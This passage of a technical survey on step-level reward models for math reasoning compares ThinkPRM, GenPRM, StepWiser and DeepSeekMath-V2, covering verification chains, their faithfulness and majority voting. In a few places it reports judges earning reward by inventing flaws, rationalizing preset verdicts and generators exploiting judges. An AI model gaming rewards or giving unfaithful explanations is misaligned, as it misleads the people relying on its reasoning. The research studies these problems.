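| Problems | MATH, through PRM800K | MATH training set | 40,000 from NuminaMath-CoT |
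| Step labels | Human | Completions and QwQ-32B, which must agree | Completions |
| Who writes the chains | QwQ-32B-Preview | QwQ-32B | The judge in training |
| Condition on a chain | All verdicts match, at most 4,096 tokens | All labels for the solution agree | Reward of 1 for a matching verdict |
| Training method | Supervised fine-tuning on 1,000 chains | Supervised fine-tuning on 23,000 examples | Reinforcement learning for 800 steps |
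| Main cost | Human labels | 32 to 128 completions per step | 14 days of labelling and 5 of training on eight GPUs |

### Whether fixed chains stop helping

Xiong and colleagues argue that judges soon stop improving when they train on a fixed set of chains, as ThinkPRM and GenPRM do. The argument has some force, because a fixed set contains only chains with the right verdict, so the judge never learns which of its own reasoning patterns lead to wrong ones. Reinforcement learning penalizes wrong verdicts, and the chains change as the judge improves.

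Their claim goes further than their evidence. They fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter model on a fixed set of chains with matching verdicts, and it scored 23.1 on ProcessBench, against 36.2 with reinforcement learning. A classifier PRM trained on the same labels scored slightly higher than the fine-tuned model, at 24.1. The training loss levelled off quickly, and they report the same for the larger model. But a flat loss doesn't show that the judge has stopped improving. A good verification can take many wordings, so even a perfect judge couldn't predict every token of an example, and its loss would stay above zero.

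The fixed set in this experiment was probably also worse than ThinkPRM's. Each chain covered one chunk and gave one of two verdicts, so a chain that guessed had an even chance of getting through the filter. To pass ThinkPRM's filter on a faulty solution, a chain has to approve each step before the first error and then reject the right one, which is much harder to do by luck. (On a sound solution, a chain that approves everything still passes.)

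Results from the other two recipes conflict with this. ThinkPRM improved on MATH-500 when its fixed set grew from 1,000 chains to 65,000, at both 1.5 billion and 14 billion parameters. GenPRM, with 7 billion parameters and 23,000 fixed examples, scored 75.2 on ProcessBench with one chain per step, while the best StepWiser judge of the same size scored 61.9. Fixed chains can therefore produce a stronger judge than StepWiser's, but this doesn't show that they are better, because GenPRM started from a reasoning model and could run code. The experiment of Xiong and colleagues supports the narrower conclusion that a small model without prior training in long reasoning gains more from practice with rewards than from loosely filtered examples. Settling the general question would require training the same reasoning model both ways, with the same labels and strictly filtered chains.

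### Right verdicts with bad arguments

All three recipes test a chain by its verdict. Suppose a chain about step 3 of the pencil solution argues that 16/64 is already in lowest terms and therefore can't equal 1/4. That is false, because 64 is 4 × 16. But the chain's verdict, "incorrect", matches the human label, so ThinkPRM's filter would keep it. Fine-tuning would then teach the judge the false argument along with the verdict. Khalifa and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that spurious chains may remain in their data.

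Chains that reach the right verdict through a bad argument were hard to remove, because PRM800K has no written explanations to compare them with. GenPRM's code gives some protection, since a false calculation may contradict the program's output, but the filter still compares only labels. StepWiser gives every token of a chain the same credit, so training makes a bad argument more likely when it ends in the right verdict. Empty arguments survive most easily on correct steps, because "this follows from the previous step" will usually be followed by a matching verdict whether or not the judge checked anything.

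A bad argument from the judge matters less if a developer only wants labels on problems like those in training. But it may give the wrong verdict on a new problem, and it misleads anyone who relies on the explanation. It also misdirects a generator that uses the judge's comments to revise its solution, a use Zhao and colleagues propose for GenPRM.

In a related task, a judge model reads two responses to a request and picks the better one. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) compares the judges' critiques with human ones and finds that judges frequently pick the right response for invalid reasons. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) reports that training on the choice alone makes the reasons worse, and that adding a reward for the reasons prevents this. One of its examples concerns a false claim that a "Geoffrey Hurd" had admitted to being hypnotised by Margaret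 Thatcher. The human experts criticised one response for bringing in Geoffrey Howe without evidence, while DeepSeek-R1 praised it for clearing up the name. Good reasons are even harder to tell from bad ones using a step label than using a choice between responses, so models that judge steps probably have the same problem, but these results don't show how large it is.

### Rewarding the reasons

The most fully described attempt to train a judge on its reasons is by DeepSeek. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a judge of whole proofs, which lists the flaws it finds and then gives a score of 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for a proof with a fatal flaw. Mathematicians scored a sample of proofs for training. With s for their score and s′ for the judge's, the reward at first was

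R = R(format) × (1 − |s′ − s|)

where R(format) is 1 if the output has the required parts and 0 otherwise. The team saw that the judge could earn the full reward on a flawed proof by inventing a flaw, as long as the score was right.

They therefore had mathematicians grade the judge's analyses as well, again with 0, 0.5 or 1, and trained a second model to predict these grades. This meta-judge (the team's term is meta-verifier) checks whether the flaws in an analysis exist and whether they justify the score. Its grade became another factor in the reward:

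R = R(format) × (1 − |s′ − s|) × R(meta)

If a proof's true score is 0.5, a judge that answers 0.5 but cites a nonexistent flaw would get a reward of 1 under the old rule. Under the new rule, the judge gets 0 if the meta-judge gives its analysis 0. Because the terms are multiplied, the judge can't make up for a bad argument with an accurate score, or the reverse.

On held-out proofs, the average grade of the judge's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores were as accurate as before. The grades came from the meta-judge, the same model used to grade the judge's analyses during training. Some of the rise may therefore reflect features that the meta-judge grades highly rather than sounder analysis, and only new grades from mathematicians could distinguish the two.

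Shao and colleagues apply the same idea to the generator. When prompted to write a proof and assess it in one go, the generator tended to rate the proof correct even where the judge easily found flaws. They have it attach an analysis to each proof, and its reward is 0.76 times the proof's score plus 0.24 times a reward for the analysis. The analysis reward is higher when the analysis gives the proof the same score as the judge does and when the meta-judge grades the analysis well. The generator therefore gets a higher reward for a flawed proof if its analysis reports the flaw.

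None of this uses step labels, since the judge gives one score to a whole proof. A meta-judge could in principle grade a chain about a single step, and Shao and colleagues argue that checking a named flaw is easier than finding one. But the experts would have to grade verification chains as well as label steps. Also, when the judge accepts a step, there is no named flaw to check, so the meta-judge would have to decide whether the chain had examined the step properly.

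Other sources of grades need different data. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* compares a meta-judge with methods that match the points in a critique against those in a human one, counting either all the points or only the main ones. Using these matching methods for mathematics would require people to write down why a step is wrong, which the PRM800K labellers didn't do. *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026) doesn't need written critiques. It trains a model to state its reasoning in a fixed format, so that software can extract individual claims and check them against known facts, and it adds a reward for true claims to the reward for the right answer. The paper grades a model's reasoning about its own task, but a judge's checks on a step often include the same kind of claim, such as the value of an expression at θ = 30°. Software could verify those claims, though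 it couldn't as easily tell whether they were the right things to check.

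## Whether the written reasoning makes the label more accurate

A judge can write a verification chain without relying on it. On one view, writing the chain lets the judge work out results it couldn't get from reading the step once, such as the value of cos 150°, and these change its verdict. On the rival view, the judge has in effect reached its verdict by the time it has read the step, and the chain only justifies that verdict in a form people can read. The score r in the formula r = h(x, s, z) would then hardly depend on the chain z.

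Language models sometimes justify answers they have already settled on. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports that 15 frontier models often wrote reasoning to support an answer they were biased towards, sometimes changing the facts between two variants of a question. The models were answering questions rather than judging steps, but judges are built from the same kind of model.

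If a judge relies on its chain to reach a verdict, one trained on the same labels without chains should be less accurate, and altering a chain should often change the verdict. If the chain only justifies a verdict the judge would have reached anyway, training without chains or altering them should make little difference. Chains may instead help mainly during training, because they explain the labels. A trained judge could then skip the chain and keep most of the benefit.

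### The same labels with and without a chain

In the closest comparison, Zhao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter judge on GenPRM's 23,000 examples with the analysis and code removed, so that it answered "Yes" or "No" for each step without reasoning first. It scored 60.0 on ProcessBench, while GenPRM scored 75.2 with one chain of thought per step. Averaged over the benchmark's four parts, accuracy was higher with the chains on both faulty solutions (68.5% against 49.7%) and sound ones (83.8% against 75.9%). Stricter judging alone would not explain the improvement, because it would have lowered accuracy on sound solutions.

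The two judges were trained on the same examples, but GenPRM's training data included QwQ-32B's explanations, while the other judge's had only one word per step. Some of the 15 points could therefore come from better training.

Zhao and colleagues also tested the parts of GenPRM separately, with eight chains per step:

| Trained on | Writes when judging | ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | Verdict only (one answer, no voting) | 60.0 |
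| Code | Code, which is run | 69.6 |
| Analysis | Analysis | 78.8 |
| Analysis and code | Code, not run | 61.5 |
| Analysis and code | Code, which is run | 66.5 |
| Analysis and code | Analysis | 79.3 |
| Analysis and code | Analysis and code, which is run | 80.5 |

Most of the gain comes from the written analysis, and writing and running code adds about one point. The rise from 60.0 to 78.8 overstates the effect of the analysis, because the analysis-only judge had eight votes and the judge it is compared with did not. Voting raised the full GenPRM's score by 5.3 points. If it raised the analysis-only judge's score by the same amount, the analysis adds about 13 or 14 points.

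The fourth and fifth rows are evidence against the idea that chains help mainly in training. GenPRM was trained on every explanation, but when it skipped the analysis and went straight to code, it lost 14 points with the code run and 18 without. It had never skipped the analysis in training, so the unfamiliar format may have hurt it. But a judge trained only on code, and so used to this format, scored just three points higher. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from the missing analysis.

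Xiong and colleagues trained two versions of StepWiser by reinforcement learning, with the same labels and rewards and without any text from a stronger model. One version wrote a chain of thought before its verdict, and the other gave its verdict immediately. With 7 billion parameters, the version that wrote chains scored 60.5 and the other scored 47.9. With 1.5 billion, the scores were 36.2 and 34.3, and writing chains gave the smaller model almost no gain on MATH or Omni-MATH.

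Xiong and colleagues suggest that a stronger model has more reasoning ability to draw on. The results fit this explanation, but they cover only two model sizes. The chains may also have made training easier, since a judge that answers in one word is more likely to give the same verdict all four times, which leaves it nothing to learn from.

Comparing StepWiser with a classifier PRM trained by supervised fine-tuning overstates the benefit of written reasoning, because StepWiser also uses reinforcement learning. At 7 billion parameters, the classifier scored 35.7 when trained on the same labels, almost 25 points below StepWiser. About half of that difference comes from reinforcement learning, which raised the score to 47.9 without chains. For the small model, reinforcement learning accounts for ten of the twelve points between the classifier and StepWiser.

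### ThinkPRM against a classifier with more labels

Khalifa and colleagues trained a classifier on 712,000 labels from PRM800K and compared it with ThinkPRM, which started from the same 14-billion-parameter model but learned from only about 8,000 labels. ThinkPRM still scored up to 8 F1 points higher on ProcessBench. It also did better when the two models chose among solutions in fields neither had trained on, by 8 percentage points in physics and 4.5 in programming. The physics set has 86 questions and the programming set 200, so these leads amount to about seven and nine more correct answers.

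The scoring rule may have put the classifier at a disadvantage. Khalifa and colleagues judged a whole solution by the classifier's score for the last step. They describe this rule for best-of-N and search, and probably used it on ProcessBench too. PRM800K's labels end at the first wrong step, so the classifier had little chance to learn how to score steps after an error. The last step of the pencil solution, "One quarter of the pencils are red", follows from the step before it and could easily get a high score. This fits Sun and colleagues' finding that the last-step rule works less well with PRM800K's labels than with Math-Shepherd's. Using the lowest step score instead might have narrowed the gap.

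ThinkPRM's advantage in best-of-N was greatest on the harder problems in MATH-500 (levels 3 to 5 out of 5). One would expect this if the chain makes the labels more accurate, since an easy step needs little reasoning to check. GenPRM's lead over the judge without chains, however, was about as large on grade-school problems as on olympiad ones, and was between 14 and 18 points on all four parts of ProcessBench.

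### A case where the chain made labels worse

In *ScalePRM*, a judge that gave only verdicts scored higher than one that also wrote rationales. Both started from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an ordinary language model, and learned from verifications by the larger Qwen3-32B. With the best training labels, the verdict-only judge scored 67.5 on ProcessBench and the other scored 65.7. The verdict-only judge led by 1.6 to 4.1 points across five ways of producing the labels.

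The table sets this beside the other comparisons in which both judges learned from the same labels. All scores are for a single chain.

| Judge | Starting model | Training | Without chain | With chain | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenPRM, 7B | Reasoning model | Imitation | 60.0 | 75.2 | +15.2 |
| StepWiser, 7B | Ordinary model | Reinforcement learning | 47.9 | 60.5 | +12.6 |
| StepWiser, 1.5B | Ordinary model | Reinforcement learning | 34.3 | 36.2 | +1.9 |
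| StepWiser variant, 1.5B | Ordinary model | Imitation | 24.1 | 23.1 | −1.0 |
| *ScalePRM*, 14B | Ordinary model | Imitation | 67.5 | 65.7 | −1.8 |

Chains helped when the judge started as a reasoning model or was trained with rewards. They didn't help when an ordinary model was only trained to imitate existing verifications. A likely explanation is that such a model learns what a check looks like but not how to do one, so its chains add mistakes. Five comparisons can't establish this, particularly as they differ in size, data and labels. GenPRM's large gain could also be partly due to a weak baseline, because a reasoning model that has to answer in one word can't write out its reasoning first.

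*ScalePRM* also used the two judges as rewards for training a 7-billion-parameter generator. The generator trained with the rationale-writing judge averaged 47.4% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 44.1% for the one trained with the other judge, and scored higher on all six. The reward used only the judge's final yes or no and a check on the format, so the rationales must have changed which solutions the judge accepted. It isn't clear why this helped the generator when the same judge did worse on ProcessBench. Writing out a check may make a judge harder to exploit. That would help in training, where the generator keeps producing new solutions and can learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses, but not on ProcessBench, where the solutions are fixed.

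### More labels instead of reasoning

A classifier PRM can come close to a reasoning judge if it has enough labels. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a classifier by Zhang and colleagues, was trained on about 344,000 examples and scored 73.5 on ProcessBench, 1.7 points below GenPRM with one chain per step. The larger versions are closer still, with the 72-billion-parameter classifier scoring 78.3 and the 32-billion-parameter GenPRM scoring 77.6.

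| | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B (classifier) | GenPRM-7B (one chain per step) |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | About 344,000 | 23,000 |
| GSM8K | 82.4 | 78.7 |
| MATH | 77.6 | 80.3 |
| OlympiadBench | 67.5 | 72.2 |
| Omni-MATH | 66.3 | 69.8 |
| Accuracy on faulty solutions, average | 62.7% | 68.5% |
| Accuracy on sound solutions, average | 88.8% | 83.8% |

The classifier is better on grade-school problems and worse on the other three parts. It raises fewer false alarms but misses more errors. Some of that difference may come only from each judge's threshold for calling a step wrong. A classifier that flagged steps a little more readily would find more errors but also raise more false alarms, and its balanced F1 might rise.

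More labels can replace much of the reasoning at the time of judging, but written reasoning still goes into preparing the labels. Zhang and colleagues filtered their labels with a language model acting as a judge, and the labels in *ScalePRM* come from verifications that Qwen3-32B wrote out. In both cases, a classifier learned to predict verdicts that another model had reached or confirmed in writing. This moves the computation from use to training, whereas GenPRM writes about 345 tokens per step every time it judges a MATH solution.

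The replacement may work less well on problems unlike those it was trained on. Khalifa and colleagues tried the same 7-billion-parameter classifier on programming problems and report that it struggled more than ThinkPRM, which was also trained only on mathematics. That test scored final solutions to 200 problems, so it is weak evidence about step labels. If this result holds more widely, a developer who can't collect labels in a new field has more reason to use chains.

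### Better verdicts or more readable ones

Fine-tuning raised the F1 score of the 1.5-billion-parameter ThinkPRM from 5.2 to 76.0, averaged over the two hardest parts of ProcessBench. The share of chains without a readable verdict fell from 53% to 2%. This is the largest F1 gain that Khalifa and colleagues report, but it doesn't show that chains help, because the model wrote them both before and after training.

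Readability explains only about 5 to 7 of the 71 points. If the unreadable chains had contained verdicts as good as those in the readable ones, the untrained model's score would have roughly doubled, to between 10 and 12. This estimate is rough, and readability would explain more if the model mostly failed to finish on solutions it would otherwise have judged correctly.

Much of the remaining gain only brought the judge up to chance. Khalifa and colleagues give scores of 39.1 and 32.7 for random guessing on the two parts, far above the untrained model's 5.0 and 5.4. These figures also suggest that the scores aren't balanced F1, since a judge that flips a coin would get 50 on that measure. They fit an ordinary F1 for recognising sound solutions. On Omni-MATH, 24.1% of the solutions are sound, so a coin flip has a precision of 24.1% and a recall of 50%:

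F1 = 2 × 0.241 × 0.5 / (0.241 + 0.5) = 0.325

On this measure, a judge that rejects everything scores 0. The untrained model's score of 5.4 means it approved at most about 12% of the sound solutions. Fine-tuning first had to stop the model from rejecting almost everything or reaching no verdict, which raised its score from about 5 to about 36. The other 40 points are above chance and reflect an ability to tell sound solutions from faulty ones.

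Readability can't explain QwQ-32B-Preview's improvement, because its score on OlympiadBench rose from 50.6 to 73.1 even though its share of unreadable verdicts almost doubled. Fine-tuning therefore improves the verdicts themselves. Measuring how much of the small model's 76.0 depends on writing a chain of thought would require fine-tuning the same model on the same thousand solutions with the verdicts alone. Khalifa and colleagues don't report such a test.

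### Does the verdict depend on what the chain says?

Benchmark scores show that some judges do better when they write, but not that the content of a chain decides its verdict. The extra tokens might help simply because they give the model more computation. Separating these explanations requires changing the chain while keeping the problem and the step fixed. With step 3 of the pencil solution, a researcher could do this in four ways:

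- Cut the chain short after a sentence or two and ask for the verdict. If it is already "incorrect" with the same confidence, the rest of the chain wasn't needed.
- Replace the chain with filler of the same length. If accuracy holds up, the judge needed the extra computation but not the words.
- Alter the argument so that it treats cancelling the digit 6 as a valid rule. A judge that relies on its chain should now tend to accept the step.
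- Ask for the verdict first and the explanation afterwards. If accuracy doesn't fall, the explanation wasn't producing the verdict.

The altered chain must not state a verdict, because the judge could copy it without following the argument. The test would then wrongly suggest that the judge relies on its reasoning.

No published study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have run these tests on a judge that labels steps. The closest is Zhao and colleagues' comparison of GenPRM with and without its analysis, but they compared average scores, not verdicts on the same step under different chains. The available evidence comes from other kinds of judgment.

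*Reasoning or Rationalization?* (2026) describes two such tests on LLaDA, a diffusion model that checks factual claims against evidence. Diffusion models can fill in the words of a text in any order, so the researchers could set the verdict first and have the model write the justification around it. When they set a wrong verdict, the model defended it with faulty logic in 37% of cases and with invented facts in 13%. In the reverse test, they gave the model corrupted justifications that left out the verdict, and its accuracy dropped to 57.3%. Yet in normal use the model settled on a verdict within the first few rounds of filling in words, so a verdict that forms early can still depend on the reasoning written after it. These figures may not apply to the step judges, which write from left to right.

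Another approach leaves the chain alone and changes something that shouldn't matter. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, had judges compare two summaries of a document, one by a language model and one by older software that extracts sentences. The texts stayed the same, but the labels saying which was which were absent, true, swapped, or replaced by an uninformative badge. A judge passes if the label makes no difference:

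P(verdict | texts, label) = P(verdict | texts)

The explanations should stay stable too. Tapwal and colleagues found substantial rationalization, in which judges adapted to the labels. Judges were much less sensitive to the labels when they had to write down their evidence and then score only from those notes.

For a step judge, an obvious cue to vary is whether the final answer is right. *ScalePRM* suggests that this would matter. When Qwen3-32B saw the known answer while verifying, it tended to approve flawed steps in solutions that reached the right answer and to reject sound steps in solutions that didn't. The paper gives this as the reason training on those verifications worked less well than training on voted ones. But they still produced a better judge than single verifications written without the answer (66.4 against 63.9, without rationales), so seeing the answer helped overall.

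Judges sometimes reach the right verdict with a bad argument, which is also easier to explain if the verdict doesn't come from the argument. When judges chose between two responses in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Gemini 2.5 Pro made the right choice but gave a flawed critique in 26% of cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 34%, and a 7-billion-parameter reasoning judge in 44%. When models solved MATH-500 problems, they very rarely reached the right answer through flawed reasoning. The paper's explanation is that a mathematics problem has many possible answers, so bad reasoning seldom reaches the right one. A verdict on a single step has only two possible values, so bad reasoning can more easily reach the right one.

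*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* measures how closely judges' reasons match those of human experts, and even the best models score only about 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some of that shortfall may be harmless, since a judge can have a good reason that the experts didn't mention.

If a chain is only a justification, its value depends on whether readers can spot a bad one. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed 800 people one example each of a model's reasoning about a moral situation. Readers reported an error in 69% of chains with a contradiction, 66% of those with an invented detail, and only 39% of those that left out a necessary step, compared with 16% of chains with no error. People who agreed with the verdict tended to trust the model and notice fewer errors, and a confident tone also made errors harder to notice. Mathematicians reading a proof check would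 probably do better than these readers did on moral questions. But a careless check that approves a correct step without testing it is also an omission, and it contains no false statement for a reader to find.

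## Sampling several verifications and voting

Readers can miss a careless check, and a developer with only one verification chain has nothing to compare it with. One remedy, called self-consistency, is to sample several chains for the same step and combine their verdicts. The judge model samples each token from a probability distribution, so its chains differ, and an arithmetic error in one may not occur in the others.

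### Votes and averages

In majority voting, each chain casts one vote, and the step gets the label with the most votes. Averaging uses the scores instead of the labels. Zhao and colleagues run GenPRM N times on a solution and average the N probabilities of "Yes":

rₖ = (1/N) × Σᵢ P(Yes | x, s₁…sₖ, z₁⁽ⁱ⁾…zₖ⁽ⁱ⁾, o₁⁽ⁱ⁾…oₖ⁽ⁱ⁾)

Here i numbers the runs, and the other symbols are the same as in the formula for a single run. They turn the average into a label with a threshold of 0.5. A mistake about step 2 may affect the same run's verdict on step 3, but it can't affect the other runs.

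Zhao and colleagues call this averaging "majority voting", although the two rules can disagree. If three runs give a step 0.45, 0.45 and 0.95, a majority vote rejects it, but averaging accepts it with a mean of 0.62. Such cases are probably rare, because trained judges mostly give scores close to 0 or 1. The average is then roughly the share of runs that accept the step.

When a judge checks a whole solution in one chain and names the first wrong step, each chain counts as a vote for that step, and the right step can win with less than half of the votes. If three chains out of eight name step 3 and no other step gets more than two votes, step 3 wins.

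### The limit of voting

Suppose that a chain labels a certain item correctly with probability p, and that the chains are independent of one another. With an odd number of chains N, the probability that the majority is right is

P(majority right) = Σ C(N, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than N/2

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k chains out of N. As N grows, the share of correct votes settles at p. If p is above one half, the majority is almost certain to be right in the end, and if p is below one half, it is almost certain to be wrong. (At exactly one half, the result stays a coin toss.)

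Some items are harder than others, so p varies. The accuracy of a single chain over a set of items is the average of p. The accuracy of the vote tends towards the share of items for which p is above one half. The table shows this for an invented set of items in three groups.

| Chance that one chain is right | Share of items | One chain | 5 votes | 25 votes | Unlimited votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
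| 0.9 | 60% | 90% | 99.1% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.6 | 25% | 60% | 68.3% | 84.6% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 15% | 20% | 5.8% | Under 0.1% | 0% |
| All items | 100% | 72% | 77.4% | 81.2% | 85% |

Going from one chain to five adds 5.4 points, and the next twenty chains add only 3.8. A few chains are enough to correct the occasional errors in the easy group, but the middle group needs many because the correct label has only a small majority. Voting makes the labels worse in the last group, where a single chain is right on a fifth of the items by luck and voting replaces those correct labels with the wrong majority label.

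The accuracy of a single chain doesn't determine how much voting can add. A judge with a probability p = 0.72 of being right on every item would approach 100% accuracy with enough votes, while a judge that gives the same verdict each time it checks an item, and is right on 72% of items, would stay at 72%.

### Eight votes on ProcessBench

Zhao and colleagues compared one run of GenPRM with eight for three sizes of the model. The scores are balanced F1.

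| Judge | Runs | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenPRM-1.5B | 1 | 52.8 | 66.6 | 55.1 | 54.5 | 57.3 |
| GenPRM-1.5B | 8 | 51.3 | 74.4 | 65.3 | 62.5 | 63.4 |
| GenPRM-7B | 1 | 78.7 | 80.3 | 72.2 | 69.8 | 75.2 |
| GenPRM-7B | 8 | 81.0 | 85.7 | 78.4 | 76.8 | 80.5 |
| GenPRM-32B | 1 | 83.1 | 81.7 | 72.8 | 72.8 | 77.6 |
| GenPRM-32B | 8 | 85.1 | 86.3 | 78.9 | 80.1 | 82.6 |

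Voting over eight verification runs raised the average by 5 to 6 points at every model size. Zhao and colleagues also trained GenPRM under eight different rules for turning completion rates into labels, and voting improved every version by 4.8 to 6.7 points. The choice of rule mattered less, since the best and worst versions were 2.9 points apart with one verification run and 2.0 points apart with eight.

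With voting, the 7-billion-parameter judge's accuracy, averaged over the four parts, rose from 68.5% to 73.5% on faulty solutions and from 83.8% to 89.3% on sound ones. Merely becoming stricter or more lenient would have raised one accuracy and lowered the other.

With eight runs, the 7-billion-parameter judge scored 80.5, while the 32-billion-parameter judge scored 77.6 with one run. If their chains are equally long, the eight runs take about 1.75 times as much compute as the single run. GenPRM writes about 2,770 tokens each time it checks a MATH solution, so eight runs write about 22,000 tokens.

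The smallest judge got slightly worse on GSM8K, the easiest part. Its accuracy on sound solutions rose from 92.7% to 97.4%, but on faulty ones it fell from 37.0% to 34.8%. This is what one would expect if most of its runs miss the same errors, so that voting removes the few runs that catch them. The fall is small, however, and GSM8K has only 400 solutions, so it could also be chance. (A separate table in the paper gives this judge 81.0 on GSM8K with eight runs. That doesn't fit the average of 63.4 and was probably copied from the row for the 7-billion-parameter judge.)

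Voting can raise accuracy even when a single run is right less than half the time. On the faulty solutions in OlympiadBench, the same judge was right 47.0% of the time with one run and 57.2% with eight. These figures are averages, and the judge's chance of being right in a single run varies between solutions. Voting helps if that chance is just above one half for enough of them.

### Voting or one call per step

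A developer with enough compute for eight chains could instead check each step in a separate call. Kim and colleagues compare the two options on ProcessBench in *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators*, using judges that were only prompted. The solutions average 7.56 steps, so one call per step takes about as many calls as eight chains that each check the whole solution. The table gives average scores over the four parts of ProcessBench.

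| Judge | One chain | Eight chains and a vote | One call per step | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 54.5 | 60.9 | 64.8 | 73.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 75.5 | 77.8 | 78.6 | 82.8 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 50.9 | 71.5 | 75.3 | 82.4 |
| QwQ-32B | 74.5 | 76.8 | 79.3 | 82.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 14.8 | Not tested | 22.1 | Not tested |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 45.0 | Not tested | 60.0 | Not tested |

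For all four reasoning models, one call per step beat voting by 0.8 to 3.9 points. A likely reason is that a judge reading the whole solution may skim the same long step in all eight chains, which voting can't fix. The ordinary language models in the last two rows also gained from separate calls.

Combining the methods worked best on average for every reasoning model. With eight chains per step, checking an average solution takes about 60 calls. For QwQ-32B, these calls raised the score by 7.5 points over a single chain. A stronger judge can help more than that, since OpenAI's o1-mini scored 87.9 on the same benchmark, above every combination in the table.

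The largest gain from voting, 20.6 points for QwQ-32B-Preview, should be treated with some caution. The model's scores with eight votes match those listed by Zhao and colleagues on all four parts, so they may come from an earlier test with a different prompt. Its chains also often fell into loops or gave no readable verdict, so voting may have helped mainly because an unreadable chain meant losing one vote out of eight instead of the whole answer.

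#### Why separate calls can lower the score on easy problems

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B improved on three parts of the benchmark but not on grade-school problems.

| Part | One chain | Eight chains and a vote | One call per step | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 83.9 | 82.2 | 80.3 | 86.6 |
| MATH | 78.1 | 80.4 | 82.2 | 85.4 |
| OlympiadBench | 72.4 | 76.2 | 77.0 | 78.9 |
| Omni-MATH | 67.7 | 72.5 | 75.0 | 80.3 |

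Accumulated false alarms could explain the fall from 83.9 to 80.3. A correct solution passes only if the judge accepts every step. If the judge wrongly rejects 5% of correct steps, and these mistakes are independent, a correct solution with eight steps passes with probability 0.95⁸, or about 66%. Separate calls may find enough extra errors to make up for this on hard problems, but there is less to gain on easy ones because a single chain already finds most of the errors.

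The 66% is a pessimistic estimate, because false alarms probably cluster in certain solutions, such as those with an unusual layout. If all the false alarms fell in 5% of the solutions, the other 95% would pass. Kim and colleagues don't report accuracy on faulty and sound solutions separately, so false alarms are only a possible explanation. They did find a similar pattern when the same models judged solutions by their final answers. Separate calls rejected more solutions with a right answer than a single verdict on the whole solution did, but they were more reliable when they accepted every step.

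If false alarms are the cause, voting on each step should help. If the false alarms are independent, five votes reduce a 5% rate to about 0.1%, and the eight-step solution passes 99% of the time. When Kim and colleagues added voting to the separate calls, the judge's score on GSM8K rose from 80.3 to 86.6. This fits the false-alarm explanation, although voting may also have helped the judge find errors.

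Voting alone lowered the same judge's score from 83.9 to 82.2. As with the smallest GenPRM, the cause could be mistakes that most chains repeat, or chance in a set of 400 solutions. False alarms can't explain the drop, because each chain still covered the whole solution.

### Mistakes that the chains share

The chains in a vote come from the same model, with the same training and usually the same prompt. If the model hasn't learned a theorem, sampling more chains won't supply it. The probability p that a chain judges a step correctly is then low for every step that depends on the theorem, so the chains tend to get the same steps wrong.

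GenPRM's results give a rough idea of how common this is. If all faulty solutions were equally hard for the 7-billion-parameter judge, and all sound solutions were equally hard too, its accuracy with one run implies that a majority vote over eight runs would be right on about 85% of the faulty solutions and 98% of the sound ones, with ties broken at random. The actual figures were 73.5% and 89.3%. The calculation is crude because GenPRM combines scores for steps rather than verdicts on whole solutions, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the judge's mistakes are concentrated in solutions where many of its runs go wrong.

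Park and colleagues measured the effect directly, though outside mathematics. They asked a model to look for planted errors in moral reasoning, of the same kinds their human readers had looked for. For each kind of error, the model checked 50 pieces of reasoning that contained it, five times each in separate calls.

- **Contradictions:** the model found every one in all five calls.
- **Invented details:** it found them in 95.6% of calls.
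- **Missing steps:** it found them in 28.4% of calls, and found only 42.0% of them even once.

The model failed to find 29 of the 50 missing steps in any of its five calls. It found the other 21 in a total of 71 calls, an average of 3.4 out of five for each step. If every missing step had been equally hard to find, with a 28.4% chance in each call, the model would have found 81% of them at least once, rather than 42%. A majority vote would have caught between 20% and 42% of the missing steps, because at least 10 and at most 21 of them must have been found in three or more calls.

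Flagging an error whenever any of the five calls reports it would have reached the full 42%, but it would also include the false alarms from all five. Changing the prompt raised detection more. The model detected 31% of missing steps with a general prompt and 79% with a prompt that described the kinds of error, and it wrongly flagged 20% of the flawless reasoning in both cases. A prompt aimed at missing steps raised detection to 90%, but false alarms rose to 50%.

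A judge of mathematical steps may do better or worse than this, but it also has no text to point to when a step is missing. The closest equivalent in mathematics is a true claim without sufficient justification, which Hard2Verify counts as wrong. If judges consistently overlook such gaps, more votes from the same prompt will add little. Judges with different prompts or underlying models are more likely to make different mistakes.

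### Disagreement as a sign of doubt

Ten votes to none and six votes to four lead to the same label, but the second result deserves less trust. Ye, Melo and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models*, turn the disagreement into a measure of uncertainty. For each step, they sample ten chains, and each chain ends with an answer to whether the step contains an error. They average the probabilities of the two answers over the chains. If q is the average probability of an error, the uncertainty is the entropy

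H = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂ (1 − q)

With this base for the logarithm, H is 0 when all chains confidently agree, 0.47 when q is 0.9, 0.97 when q is 0.6, and 1, its maximum, when q is 0.5. A simpler version replaces the probabilities with the share of votes, so it also works for models whose probabilities the user can't see.

Ye and colleagues tested the measure with Qwen2-Math-72B-Instruct on 1,152 steps from PRM800K. They took each step's label from one further chain, sampled with little randomness, and checked whether H was higher for the wrong labels. They report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong label has a higher H than a randomly chosen right one. A useless measure scores about 0.5.

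| Measure of uncertainty | AUROC |
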